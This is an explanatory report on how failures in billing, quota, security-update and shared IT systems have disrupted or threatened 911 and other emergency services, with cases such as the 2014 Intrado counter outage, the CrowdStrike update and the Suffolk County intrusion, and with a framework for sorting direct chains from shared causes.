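# How failures in billing, baggage and other business software can disable emergency services, and how to find the dependencies first

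## How an emergency call reaches help and what it depends on

An emergency call service lets anyone dial a short number, such as 911, 999, 112 or 000, and reach a person who can send police, a fire crew or an ambulance. That person works in an emergency call centre, which US documents call a public safety answering point (PSAP). The call reaches the centre over the network of at least one phone company, and the person who answers relies on computers, radios and software owned by several organisations. Much of this equipment is also used for ordinary business. For example, a fibre cable may carry office traffic alongside 911 calls, and payroll clerks and dispatchers may log in through the same directory. A fault in something its owner regards as office equipment can therefore stop a call from arriving or leave an ambulance crew without an address.

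### The older US network

A call from a mobile phone first reaches a tower and its base station, which may belong to a company other than the caller's carrier. It then goes to the carrier's switching centre and on to a selective router, which collects emergency calls and directs each one to a call centre. The call therefore passes through commercial equipment before it reaches anything the emergency agency owns, according to *Public Safety Communications Dependencies on Non-Agency Infrastructure and Services* (2020), a paper by SAFECOM and NCSWIC, two US bodies of emergency responders and state communications officials.

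The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, describes the next steps in *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026), the order that updated its 911 reliability rules. The selective router chooses a local call centre by comparing the caller's location with the area each centre serves. It relies on two databases, one of valid street addresses and one that pairs phone numbers with those addresses. The call then travels to the telephone exchange that serves the chosen centre, and from there to the centre, typically over dedicated lines. When the call arrives, the centre queries the phone number database again to check the location and callback number.

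The location service, which gives the network and the call centre the caller's location, is therefore used twice. Bad data at the router can send the call to the wrong centre. If only the second lookup fails, the call-taker can still ask the caller for the address. That takes seconds with a calm caller at home, but far longer with someone who is lost or cannot speak.

Every stage needs electricity and intact cables. After a windstorm in June 2012, eleven call centres in West Virginia could not receive 911 calls for up to twelve hours. Correct settings are just as necessary. On 8 March 2017, AT&T accidentally interfered with 911 routing while making planned changes to its mobile voice network, and calls from about 12,600 people failed over about five hours. Another planned change in May caused 2,600 calls to fail in 47 minutes.

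### Next Generation 911

Next Generation 911 (NG911) replaces telephone circuits with internet technology. The caller's carrier either sends the call as internet data from the start or converts it at a gateway. The carrier may pay another company to carry the call over high-capacity fibre, where it travels with ordinary traffic or is bundled with other carriers' 911 calls. The call then enters a network that a state or local 911 authority, or its contractor, manages for emergency traffic.

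A firewall at the edge of that network filters incoming traffic, and it can stop emergency calls if it wrongly rejects them. Behind it, a routing engine looks up which call centre covers the caller's location, using a database, then applies the authority's rules on factors such as priority, time of day and load, and delivers the call.

Addresses come from carriers' records, so the emergency service depends on an ordinary sales process. According to the Washington Military Department's *Next Generation 911 (NG911)*, phone companies check a customer's street address against a copy of the emergency routing data when they sell the service. If that check broke, no call would fail that day, but a wrong address could stay in the records until the customer needed an ambulance.

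Few US callers depend on only one of the two designs. By June 2026, 911 authorities had issued more than 190 requests for carriers to begin the first phase of the change, covering over 2,200 call centres, but only one for the second. Mixed networks can keep the selective routers and old databases while adding the new routing services, using gateways to translate between them. A call may then depend on parts of both systems.

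NG911 can also reroute calls around damage, which the older network did poorly. But it concentrates calls that the older network handled locally, typically gathering them across wide regions and carrying them a long way. The FCC lists 911 outages since March 2025 in Pennsylvania, Mississippi, Louisiana, Alabama, Wyoming and Montana, and attributes some of them to single fibre cuts. Several of these outages began in the links between carriers' networks and the emergency network, where one fault can cut off dozens or even hundreds of call centres.

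In Britain and Australia, operators direct emergency calls, a job done by a router in the US network. BT operators answer 999 calls in Britain, ask which service the caller needs and connect the caller to that service's control room. Telstra operators do the same for 000 calls in Australia. An operator can notice a dead line and try another control room. But this arrangement makes the whole country rely on one company's answering platform, and every call has to be answered twice before help sets out.

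### Inside the call centre

The call-taker needs a working phone position, a login and a place on the staff roster. The login usually depends on a directory, a central list of users and passwords that may serve a whole county government. If the directory fails, staff who have already signed in can often keep working, but the next shift cannot sign in. A roster failure is less disruptive, because a supervisor with a printed copy can manage for days.

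Dispatch software records the incident and assigns police, fire or ambulance crews. It depends on maps, the location service and the supplier's servers or updates. When the software stops, dispatchers can write incidents on paper and track crews on a board. Such a way of working without a system is called a fallback.

Dispatchers usually send crews their orders by radio. A hand-held radio sends its signal to a repeater, a relay station that passes it on to base stations and other radios. Larger radio systems connect these stations over internet links, and agencies often lease space for their antennas on private buildings. So even an agency that owns its radio system may depend on a landlord, an internet provider and a fuel supplier for its generators.

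Clocks are the easiest of these supports to forget. Radio systems that send one message from several towers at once need the towers' clocks to be very precisely synchronised. Kerberos, a common login protocol, by default rejects logins from a computer whose clock is more than five minutes out. The *SAFECOM Nationwide Survey* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), found that only 6% of local police, fire, ambulance and call-centre organisations with written communications procedures covered positioning, navigation and timing in them.

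| Stage | Main supports | Usual effect of losing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Power, towers, links, routing settings | That carrier's callers cannot get through |
| Transport and gateways | Fibre, conversion equipment | Calls from many carriers fail to arrive |
| Firewall and routing | Power, rules, map data | Calls fail to arrive unless another route takes over |
| Location service | Address records, databases | Calls go astray, or arrive without an address |
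| Call-taking | Phone software, logins, staff | Calls arrive but nobody answers, unless a neighbouring centre does |
| Dispatch software | Servers, logins, clock, supplier | Dispatch slows while staff use paper |
| Radio | Power, tower sites, links, clock | Dispatch slows while staff reach crews by phone |

The last two rows describe slower help, which may come too late for a patient in cardiac arrest. Slow dispatch can also leave calls unanswered. Ten people who each spend three minutes on a call can handle 200 calls an hour. If paper forms stretch each call to five minutes, they can handle only 120, and on a busy night any callers beyond that number have to wait.

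### How often the fault lies elsewhere

SAFECOM and NCSWIC report that more than 35% of respondents to a 2018 survey had their ability to communicate affected by failures of equipment outside their organisation's control. The Department of Homeland Security's *2018 SAFECOM Nationwide Survey Results* (2018) is based on 2,738 responses from local police, fire, ambulance and call-centre organisations, weighted to match the national mix. The figure is therefore a fair measure of how widely agencies are affected by failures they don't control, but it doesn't count incidents or separate broken phone lines from broken business software.

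In the later survey, from 2023, 57% of organisations reported that unplanned failures of systems or equipment, whoever owned them, had hampered communication to some or a great extent. The share was 61% among call centres, according to the detailed tables from CISA (2024). More than a third of organisations had no backup for voice, and 40% had none for data.

A 2025 survey by NENA, the US association for 911 professionals, and Carbyne, which sells emergency call technology, found a higher figure. ISE Magazine's *Burnout, Cyber Vulnerability, and Outdated Technology Threaten Emergency Service Readiness* reports that 88% of call centres had some kind of technology outage in the past year, up from 75% in 2024. Carbyne has an interest in the result, and the figure may include trivial faults. Press accounts differ on the causes. ISE Magazine says the outages were often outside the centre's control,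 while StateScoop attributes them to ageing equipment and cyberattacks. Outside faults are clearly common, but these surveys cannot show how many began in billing, baggage or other office software.

### Dependencies and the forms they take

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. In the narrow sense, a system depends on whatever it needs in order to work, as dispatch software needs electricity. The paper's definition is a little wider and covers any link by which one infrastructure "influences or is reliant upon the state of the other" (quoted in Petit and Lewis, 2015). "Influences" brings in systems that a call centre doesn't need. For example, a call centre can work without the county's payroll program, but if the two share a network, a fault that makes the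 payroll program flood that network can still cut off the centre. A search limited to what the centre needs would miss this link.

Power grids and communication networks depend on each other, because grids use the networks for monitoring and control and the networks need power. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, modelled such a pair using US outage records from 2015 to 2023. In their worst recurring scenarios, communication components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of the power grid's nodes. This simulation result may not hold for a particular county, but it is a reason to doubt that phone service will outlast a blackout.

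A cascading failure is a failure in one system that causes failures in others, and it can start with a small fault. In *System and Sector Interdependencies*, Peerenboom and Fisher trace official US concern about interdependency to a 1997 presidential commission, which warned that minor and routine events are more likely to do widespread damage when systems depend on each other.

Rinaldi and colleagues divide interdependencies into four kinds, including physical, cyber and geographic. Penn State World Campus reprints their examples for a course on health care infrastructure. A physical interdependency involves goods, as when a railway brings coal to a power station that supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency involves information, as when a power grid relies on signals from computerised controls. A geographic interdependency comes only from being close together. If a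 power line and a fibre cable hang under the same bridge, damage to the bridge can cut both, even though neither needs the other.

The fourth kind, logical interdependency, covers every link that is not physical, cyber or geographic, and it often results from human decisions. Cheap gasoline, for example, leads more people to drive on holiday, which congests the roads. For a call centre, the link might be a contract clause that lets a supplier suspend an account. An engineer who traced only the cables and data feeds would miss it.

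The four kinds overlap, and a link can belong to more than one. They serve best as prompts in a search.

### Why ratings miss what others need

Most organisations rank their systems by how long they could manage without each one and what losing it would cost them. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, and the ranking is usually right for the owner. If a phone company loses its address-checking tool for a day, it loses some sales. A wrong address recorded that day could also misdirect an ambulance the following year, but the company has little reason to count that, and the staff who rank the systems may not know that the emergency service uses those addresses.

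The result is hidden criticality, where a system is rated low even though an essential service needs it or can be stopped by it. Some of these systems are also single points of failure, meaning that their failure alone stops the whole service. The fibre routes between carriers and the emergency network are a documented example. The FCC admits that neither it nor local 911 authorities could see how the companies on those routes protected their lines, even as faults there cut off callers across whole states.

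Ratings also become outdated, because a system can gain a new user without anyone revising its rating. The people who could notice the change are often missing from decision-making groups. CISA found that, among local organisations whose groups include people from outside the emergency services, 33% included information technology advisers or providers and 25% included the private sector.

### Three classes of case

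A business system and an emergency service can fail on the same day without one causing the other to fail. The case is a direct chain if the emergency service would have kept working had the business system not failed. The fault in the business system itself then caused the emergency failure, and the remedy is to cut or guard the link between them.

If an emergency service would have failed even with the business system working, the two failures had a shared cause. In July 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers at airlines and at some 911 centres because both ran the company's security software. The airlines' failures did not cause the 911 failures, so separating the airlines' systems from the call centres' would not have kept the call centres running.

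In the third class, the business system failed but the emergency service kept working. Such cases seldom make the news, and leaving them out would make business software look more dangerous than it is. Each case also needs checking to find out why the service kept working. There may have been no link between the two systems, or staff may have switched to a fallback in time. Only the second explanation leaves a dependency to fix.

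## Billing, metering and counting functions that can stop a service

Most of the counting and measuring that companies do for billing happens separately from the service they sell. A phone company, for example, adds up the month's calls after people have made them, so a mistake produces a wrong bill. The risk to the service is greater when a call or request has to wait for the count, or when the count can trigger a control that slows or stops the service. A company can also shut down a working service because it can no longer charge for it.

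### A counter reaches its limit

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 9 April 2014, a routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, stopped delivering 911 calls to 81 call centres in seven states. The outage lasted up to six hours and more than 6,600 calls failed, according to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). The affected counties had over 11 million residents. FCC staff found no sign that anyone had died as a result.

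The Englewood centre belonged to Intrado, which supplied some part of 911 service to over 3,000 of the roughly 6,000 US call centres. Washington, the worst-hit state, had hired the phone company CenturyLink to run its 911 network, and CenturyLink had hired Intrado.

Intrado's router first worked out which call centre should take a call. Many centres still received calls over older lines called CAMA trunks. CAMA stands for centralized automatic message accounting, a technique phone companies first used to bill long-distance calls. For calls over these trunks, a software module had to choose a line and log each choice under the next number in a sequence. Intrado's programmers had set an upper limit on that number. At 11:54 p.m. the module reached the limit, could add no more log entries and stopped assigning lines. The router waited for a reply until its timers ran out, and callers heard a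 busy signal or a failure message. Calls to centres with internet connections needed no log entry and still went through.

Intrado's limit was 40 million calls, according to the Washington State Attorney General's *Utilities and Transportation Commission to decide penalty following Jan. 12 hearing*. An FCC official called the limit "arbitrary", according to Urgent Communications' *Multistate 911 outage could lead to changes in emergency-calling regulations, operations*. A phone system can put a 911 call through without first making a permanent numbered record of it. Intrado later planned to replace the log entries with a method that tracks lines in the computer's memory.

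A test with a few thousand calls would not have exposed the fault, but the number of days left could have been calculated by subtracting the current count from the limit and dividing the result by the number of calls per day. At 20,000 calls a day, for example, a system whose counter starts at zero would work normally for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, before the counter reached 40 million.

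Intrado had a second routing centre in Miami that could have taken over at once. But calls did not switch there automatically because the monitoring software ranked the fault as low-level, a default setting that a system administrator had accepted. The first alarms came an hour after the failure. Thousands followed, but the software grouped them in a summary and staff did not see what they meant. An unrelated 911 outage in Oregon also misled the technicians. At about 6 a.m. they found the fault and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost immediately.

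When a call centre's lines fail, it usually sends calls to a neighbouring centre. That seldom helped in this outage, because many of the neighbours relied on Englewood too. Brunswick County in North Carolina did transfer its calls to a backup centre and lost none. Many centres elsewhere had no warning. Government Technology's *CenturyLink Fine up to $2.9M Suggested for Big 911 Failure in Washington* reports that police and call-centre staff in Washington heard about the outage from residents or neighbouring departments. Several centres in northern California didn't learn that they had lost calls until FCC investigators contacted them. Few people call at that hour, so an outage looks much like a quiet night. One woman in Everett, Washington, tried 37 times to reach 911 while a man was breaking into her home.

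Intrado raised the limit and began checking the count weekly. It also added an alarm that measures the share of calls completed in a 15-minute period, and a way to send any single failed call to the other centre. These last two changes guard against faults nobody has foreseen, because they respond to failed calls whatever the cause. In 2015 the FCC announced that CenturyLink had agreed to pay $16 million and Intrado $1.4 million to settle the federal investigation.

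This failure shows how record-keeping can stop a service when the software must finish the record before doing the work. It involved neither a direct chain nor a shared cause, since the counter was part of the emergency routing system and no separate business system failed.

### A commercial limit slows a fire department

In the summer of 2018, the Santa Clara County fire department in California sent a command vehicle to the Mendocino Complex fire, then the largest in the state's recorded history. The crew used a Verizon mobile connection to track and direct firefighters and equipment. Anthony Bowden, the county fire chief, described problems with the connection in a sworn declaration to a federal court.

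The department had a plan that Verizon sold as unlimited, but its terms let Verizon slow the connection once a device had used 25 gigabytes in a billing month. The vehicle passed that amount, and its connection slowed to one two-hundredth of its normal speed or less. At that rate, a map that normally loads in ten seconds takes more than half an hour. The crew used other agencies' connections and their own phones. When the department asked Verizon to remove the speed restriction, a representative steered it towards a more expensive plan, and the speed recovered only after the department agreed to pay more than twice as much.

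Verizon said its practice was to remove such limits for emergency responders who asked, and that its staff had made a mistake. Bowden had a reason to stress the harm, because the declaration supported a lawsuit to restore net neutrality rules, which restrict how internet providers treat different traffic. But Verizon did not deny slowing the connection, and emails filed with the declaration show that the department had complained about the same problem weeks earlier.

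A commercial rule directly slowed the coordination of a fire response but did not stop it. Nobody has shown that the delay led to a death or the loss of a building. The metering software worked correctly throughout, so an engineer looking only for unreliable systems would have missed it. The weak point was the exemption, which depended on a firefighter finding the right Verizon employee during a fire. California later passed a law against slowing emergency agencies' data during a declared emergency.

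### A quota check in front of every request

Verizon's limit affected one customer, but a cloud provider can apply the same kind of limit to all its customers at once, because their programs send requests through shared software. That software checks whether each customer has permission and is within its quota, the amount of use allowed. Google Cloud, which rents out computers and software services, calls this software Service Control.

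On 29 May 2025 Google added new quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, which normally confines a fault to one region. But according to the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, the new code stayed inactive until someone made a particular kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it.

That change came on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time. It contained blank fields, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, according to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025). In every region, Service Control tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed. Google's programmers had not written code to handle such an error, and they had left out a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few users first. With a flag, Google would have caught the fault in testing, according to the copy of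 its report published by Ventrata.

Programs that sent requests to Google received errors. BTW Media reports that machines already running mostly kept working, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or adding to them. GitLab, a platform for software developers, gave the outage its highest severity rating. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the outage affected its users for 2 hours 56 minutes. The whole incident lasted almost seven and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

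TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* records that Google restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check. The bypass worked because Google could serve requests without the check. One region took longer because its quota database became overloaded. A check "fails closed" if its own failure blocks requests, and "fails open" if requests continue without it. A quota check that fails open for two hours costs the provider money because some customers use more than they should, but one that fails closed can stop service for everyone. Google promised to make Service Control fail open.

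Failing open doesn't suit every check. If a login check failed open, strangers could read police records or send false orders to crews. The two kinds of check are often part of the same software, and an emergency service that rents cloud systems needs to know how each behaves when it fails.

None of these accounts reports that an emergency call centre stopped working, so the outage is neither a direct chain nor a shared cause. Dispatch software on a rented machine might have kept running, but it would have had trouble if it needed to fetch a file or check a login through Google each time a call-taker opened an incident.

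### False billing data and automatic shutdowns

A billing system can also threaten a service that doesn't wait for a response from it. In July 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, showed customers greatly inflated estimates of their bills. TNW's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* reports that one customer, who had paid $0.19 the month before, saw an estimate of nearly $2.5 billion.

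AWS stores prices separately from its measurements of use, so it needs to know the unit of each price to calculate a charge. AWS traced the error to a configuration change that stopped updates to its unit conversion data, according to the company statement quoted by The Stack (2026). In *AWS*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, nprateem reported an estimate of $1.7 billion against normal use of under $5 a month. Another commenter, who had dealt with an earlier error of this kind at AWS, said someone had left the unit out of a price meant to be about five cents per gigabyte. The system charged five cents per byte instead, about a billion times too much.

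The timeline below, in Pacific time, combines the company statement with the running updates preserved in IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July, 7:38 p.m. | AWS begins to show wrong estimates |
| 7:46 p.m. | An alarm detects abnormal costs, but neither halts the calculation nor alerts engineers |
| 17 July, 12:19 a.m. | Customers' complaints alert AWS |
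| 3:03 a.m. | AWS reports that the fault lies in unit pricing |
| 3:52 a.m. | AWS reports that it has paused the calculation |
| 7:53 a.m. | AWS reports that undoing a recent change has not solved the problem |
| 9:59 a.m. | AWS reports that it has fixed the cause and is replacing the wrong data |
| 18 July, 6:00 a.m. | The period of wrong estimates ends, by AWS's later account |

The alarm went off within eight minutes, but engineers only learned of the problem four and a half hours later, from customers. Wrong estimates could spread for about eight hours before the pause. AWS has since changed its alarms so that they stop the calculation and notify staff.

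AWS said the error affected estimates but not actual invoices. But customers use estimates to control their spending, and the inflated figures set off false budget alerts. The figures also reached other companies' tools. DoiT (2026), which sells software for managing cloud costs, warned that its own alerts and budgets might be wrong. AWS was still replacing data on 19 July.

According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, an account owner can set a spending threshold that triggers an action as well as an email alert. The action can withdraw permissions or target particular servers or databases. In the setup form described in AWS's *Configuring a budget action*, the owner chooses whether the action runs automatically or waits for approval. In an AWS example (2021), a single threshold both blocks new servers and shuts down specific ones that are already running.

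AWS explains that either actual or forecast spending can be the trigger, so a server could stop because of costs its owner has not yet incurred. An add-on from AWS sends a warning at 80% of the budget and starts the owner's chosen action at 90%.

If a wrong price pushes the estimate over the threshold, AWS stops the servers that the owner listed, without anyone having to make a decision on the day. An error far smaller than a billion dollars can cause this. If an account has a $1,000 budget and normally spends $800, an estimate that is 25% too high reaches the threshold. The Stack reports that some customers saw increases that were large but believable. People are less likely to recognise those as mistakes.

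There is no documented case of the July error causing an automatic shutdown. The technology site tbreak says automated reactions could "in theory" have paused services, but it gives no example. AWS's statement mentions false alerts but not budget actions. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no server stopped, since a company that lost one for an hour would have little reason to announce it.

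At least one customer did lose systems, but by deleting them manually. TNW quotes a user who panicked and "destroyed everything on this account". That person could have done the same with no budget action in place. A clear warning beside the false figure might have prevented the deletion, but it would not stop an automatic action. No report of the AWS error mentions harm to an emergency service, so the error was neither a direct chain nor a shared cause.

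### When the owner cannot bill or approve treatment

People may also stop a service that still works. On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers, malicious software that locks files so that criminals can demand payment. The company shut down its whole pipeline, although it found no sign that the attackers had reached the computers that run the pumps and valves. It began to restart the pipeline five days later.

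Accounts differ on why Colonial Pipeline stopped its pipeline after the cyberattack. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company did so to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's controls. CNN reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the billing system was compromised and the company feared it could not work out what customers owed. That would be a serious problem because the fuel belongs to many shippers, and the operator must record what each one puts in and takes out.

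Blount spoke publicly to Congress, but he had reason to prefer an explanation based on safety, and CNN's sources were anonymous. Both accounts may be partly right. Staff ordered the shutdown little more than an hour after finding the ransom note, which fits an attempt to contain an attack they did not yet understand. Billing trouble could better explain any reluctance to restart. To prevent a similar shutdown, the company needed better separation between its office and control networks if it feared the attack would spread, or a way to record deliveries by hand and send invoices later if the problem was billing.

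Drivers rushed to buy fuel and many filling stations ran dry. Many police and ambulance agencies keep their own fuel tanks, and there is no well-documented case of an emergency service failing because of the shutdown. The case is therefore neither a direct chain nor a shared cause for emergency services, although it may have been a direct chain from billing to fuel supply if CNN's sources were right.

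The Change Healthcare attack had a clearer effect on patients. Change, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance checks, approval requests and payment claims between US insurers and the hospitals and pharmacies that serve their members. Change disconnected its systems after criminals attacked it with ransomware on 21 February 2024.

During the Change Healthcare outage, hospitals still had their doctors, beds and scanners. But US insurers often have to approve an expensive treatment before a hospital provides it, and many of those requests went through Change. Without an answer, a hospital could delay the treatment or provide it and risk not being paid. Pharmacies had a similar problem when they could not confirm a customer's insurance.

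The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals about the attack in March 2024. Of these, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, including delays in approving medically necessary treatment. Financial effects were reported by 94%, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. The association represents hospitals and was asking for financial help for them at the time, and badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to respond. "Direct effect" also covers anything from a short delay to a cancelled operation. The survey is good evidence that the disruption was widespread, but it cannot show how many patients were harmed.

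This was a direct chain for planned treatment, because the failure of a payment and approval system itself delayed care. For emergency services it was neither a direct chain nor a shared cause, partly for a legal reason. Since 1986, US law has required hospitals with emergency departments to examine anyone who arrives with a possible emergency and to stabilise those who need it, whether or not they can pay. Staff may not delay the examination or treatment to ask about insurance, so an emergency patient's first treatment does not wait for the payment system. However, a hospital that goes unpaid for months may run short of money for staff and supplies.

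### Emergency calls that skip the credit check

A mobile phone normally identifies itself to the network with its SIM card, and the network looks up the customer's subscription. If the customer pays in advance, a charging system also checks the remaining credit. A fault in the subscription lookup or the charging system can block an ordinary call.

International mobile standards from 3GPP, a group of standards bodies, provide another way to connect emergency calls. On a 4G network, the phone marks its connection request as an emergency. The network can then use stored emergency settings instead of the customer's record, and it can let the phone connect even if the identity check fails. The caller gets this exemption automatically by dialling, without having to ask for it as a firefighter with a slowed data connection did. It takes effect before any credit check, so a broken charging system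 does not block the call.

Each country decides which phones can make emergency calls. FCC rules require US mobile carriers to pass on 911 calls without first checking that the caller is a valid customer. British networks require a SIM card, because phones without one were used for many hoax calls. Another drawback of open access is that a phone with no active subscription has no normal number, so a call-taker may be unable to ring back if the line drops.

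Internet phone services may lack this protection. The FCC's report on the 2014 outage warned that a home or office internet phone may have to register with its provider before it can make any call, and that the registration server may first consult an accounting server. If that check fails, the customer may be unable to call 911. One way to find this dependency is to ask the provider what happens to an emergency call when the accounting server is down.

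The mobile exemption also covers only the carrier's own checks, so it cannot help a call that fails further along the route. During the 2014 outage, 3,555 of the 3,598 mobile calls to 911 in Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina failed.

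## Software, networks and logins shared with emergency services

A county government often buys one security product, runs one network and keeps one login directory for all its departments. Sharing costs less than equipping the 911 centre separately, and one small team can maintain everything. But a clerk who records house sales and a dispatcher who sends ambulances can then lose the use of their computers at the same time, even if their programs exchange no data.

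Sometimes the shared component itself breaks, as when a bad update crashes every computer that loads it. This is a shared cause. In other cases, an intruder gets into an office system and staff carry out a precautionary shutdown, disconnecting everything the intruder might reach to protect it, including dispatch computers that still work. This is usually a direct chain, because the dispatch computers would have stayed on if the office system had been secure.

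### A faulty update reaches airlines and call centres

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. It runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine and not just one program. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 12:09 a.m. Eastern time on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file that made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. The American Hospital Association attributed the crashes to an undetected error in a "rapid response" update, which CrowdStrike sends out quickly to counter new threats.

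CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. They could not finish starting, so they could not download a repair, and technicians had to go to them one by one. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon as a sensible precaution against bad updates, but they received the file anyway because the delay did not apply to these small files.

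CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike's Update* (2024). But the customers of Falcon, the software being updated, were mostly large organisations, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. In Phoenix, the outage affected both Sky Harbor airport and the police department's 911 centre, the local station ABC15 reported.

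### What the call centres lost

Staff in Phoenix still answered 911 calls, but the dispatch software had stopped, so they wrote down the details by hand. Police said the trouble began late on Thursday night. TIME reported that the systems were working again by 8:49 a.m. Eastern time (5:49 a.m. in Phoenix). If the 911 centre's computers crashed as soon as CrowdStrike sent the file, staff could have been recording calls by hand for up to eight hours and 40 minutes.

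Portland, Oregon, lost its dispatch software the same evening and had it back by 6 a.m. The city said that the period of manual call-taking was brief and that callers could reach 911 throughout. The mayor still declared an emergency at 3 a.m. because the update had also hit other city computers and servers.

Just after 1 a.m., call-takers in New Hampshire's 911 service could see calls arriving on their screens but could not answer them, according to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications' *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024). Staff switched to backup systems and called back the callers they had missed. Calls were arriving normally on the backup by 3:30 a.m., and the main servers were working again at about 4 a.m.

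Something similar happened in Edmonton, Canada, where police and fire calls arrive over an internet phone system. The police handled about 146 emergency calls during the disruption, according to Edmonton Police Service's *9-1-1 lines restored after overnight disruption* (2024). Operators could still see the numbers of callers whose calls had dropped, and rang them back on mobile phones. The police found no sign that the outage had led to serious harm.

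| Place | What failed | What kept working | Working again (local time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Dispatch software | Calls and answering | By 5:49 a.m. |
| Portland | Dispatch software | Calls and answering | By 6 a.m. |
| New Hampshire | Answering of calls | Display of incoming calls | Backup by 3:30 a.m., main servers about 4 a.m. |
| Edmonton | Internet phone system, in part | Display of dropped calls, mobile phones | By 4 a.m. |

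The damage from the bad file depended on which computers ran Falcon. Staff worked more slowly where it crashed only the dispatch software, but where it crashed the computers that connect calls, people in danger could not get an answer, and an operator could help them only by calling back. In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the authorities had to publish other numbers to call instead of 911. The phone networks kept running, as the Congressional Research Service noted, although some phone companies had trouble with their business systems.

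The outage also affected equipment outside the call centres. Police in Columbus, Ohio, could not access licence plate records from their cars, and firefighters there could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles. The City of Dallas (2024), however, announced while still assessing the damage to its systems that 911 calls were arriving and dispatchers were sending crews as usual.

A second server does not protect against this kind of fault if it runs the same security software and receives the same file. New Hampshire's announcement does not explain why its backup survived. Anyone learning from the case would need to know the reason, because a backup that happened to be switched off that night would have survived by luck.

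Emergency systems came back well before most government computers. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* reports that several states restored their core operations within 24 hours but took up to a week to repair every machine. Oklahoma had to deal with 819 servers and about 10,000 other devices. With so many machines to visit, technicians needed to know which ones the 911 centre depended on.

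### Bill payment and patient monitoring fail together

The most systematic measurement of that day's damage is *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which covers hospitals. The team used a system it had built to detect ransomware attacks. The system sent test signals to hospitals' internet addresses every three hours and counted the replies. Every two and a half hours, it also checked the interfaces through which other software reads patients' records. The team compared 19 July with the two weeks before and after. They counted a hospital as disrupted if an interface stopped responding or if the number of replies moved at least two standard deviations from its recent average, well outside the usual variation.

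By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had a disruption. The researchers then tried to identify each of the 1,098 services that had stopped responding. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 were operational, including staff rosters and bill payment, and 58 supported research. The rest were unrelated to care or could not be identified. Recovery took less than six hours in 58% of cases and more than 48 hours in about 8%.

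CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". In a statement printed in *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* (Becker's Hospital Review), a spokesperson said the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or Falcon. The spokesperson also pointed to a separate outage in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at about the same time.

The record interfaces had 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. But comparing dates cannot distinguish outages caused by the update from unrelated ones at the same time, so the 759 hospitals may include some that the update never touched. The scans also missed systems that cannot be seen from the internet, which would make the count too low. Tully and colleagues describe the link between the update and the outages as an association, and they did not measure harm to patients.

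The uncertainty about the total matters less here than the range of services that failed. Rosters, payment pages and patient monitoring went down within hours of each other, and there is no sign that the payment pages brought down the patient monitoring.

### Firewalls in the path of the call

Security equipment can also stop emergency calls without any office system failing. For about two hours on 18 June 2024, a firewall meant to protect the Next Generation 911 network in Massachusetts prevented calls from reaching call centres across the state. The state found no cyberattack.

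Pennsylvania had an intermittent 911 outage on 11 July 2025, after an error in a firewall's operating system. Comtech, the contractor that ran the 911 network in both states, fixed the problem within hours, according to The Center Square's *'Root cause' of 911 disruption still under investigation*. Pennsylvania's network handled more than 47,000 calls over the following weekend, or close to 800 an hour, so even a short statewide failure could affect many people.

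In both states the firewall belonged to the emergency network, so these failures were neither direct chains nor shared causes. They still matter when searching for dependencies, because an inventory may list a firewall under office security even though emergency calls pass through it.

### A way in through the county clerk

The hackers who attacked Suffolk County, New York, first entered the network of the county clerk, whose office keeps property records. They got in during December 2021 and stayed for months, according to Newsday's *Suffolk cyber incursion began a week before full-scale attack, report says*, which describes the findings of Unit 42, a forensic firm the county hired. The clerk's office had not fully repaired a known flaw in Log4j, a free program that many other programs use to record their activity. The hackers also found a folder of passwords on the clerk's network. The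 county executive said they moved into the wider county network 18 days before they launched the attack.

Someone in the county's information technology department had made an exception to the firewall at the edge of the county's network. Because of this "pass-through", the firewall let internet traffic for the clerk's office through without inspecting it, which left only the clerk's own firewall as protection. Messenger Papers' *County Legislature Issues Final Report on Cyber Attack* reports that the clerk's firewall had reached its manufacturer's end-of-life date in 2019. A committee of the county legislature concluded that the pass-through had put the entire county at risk.

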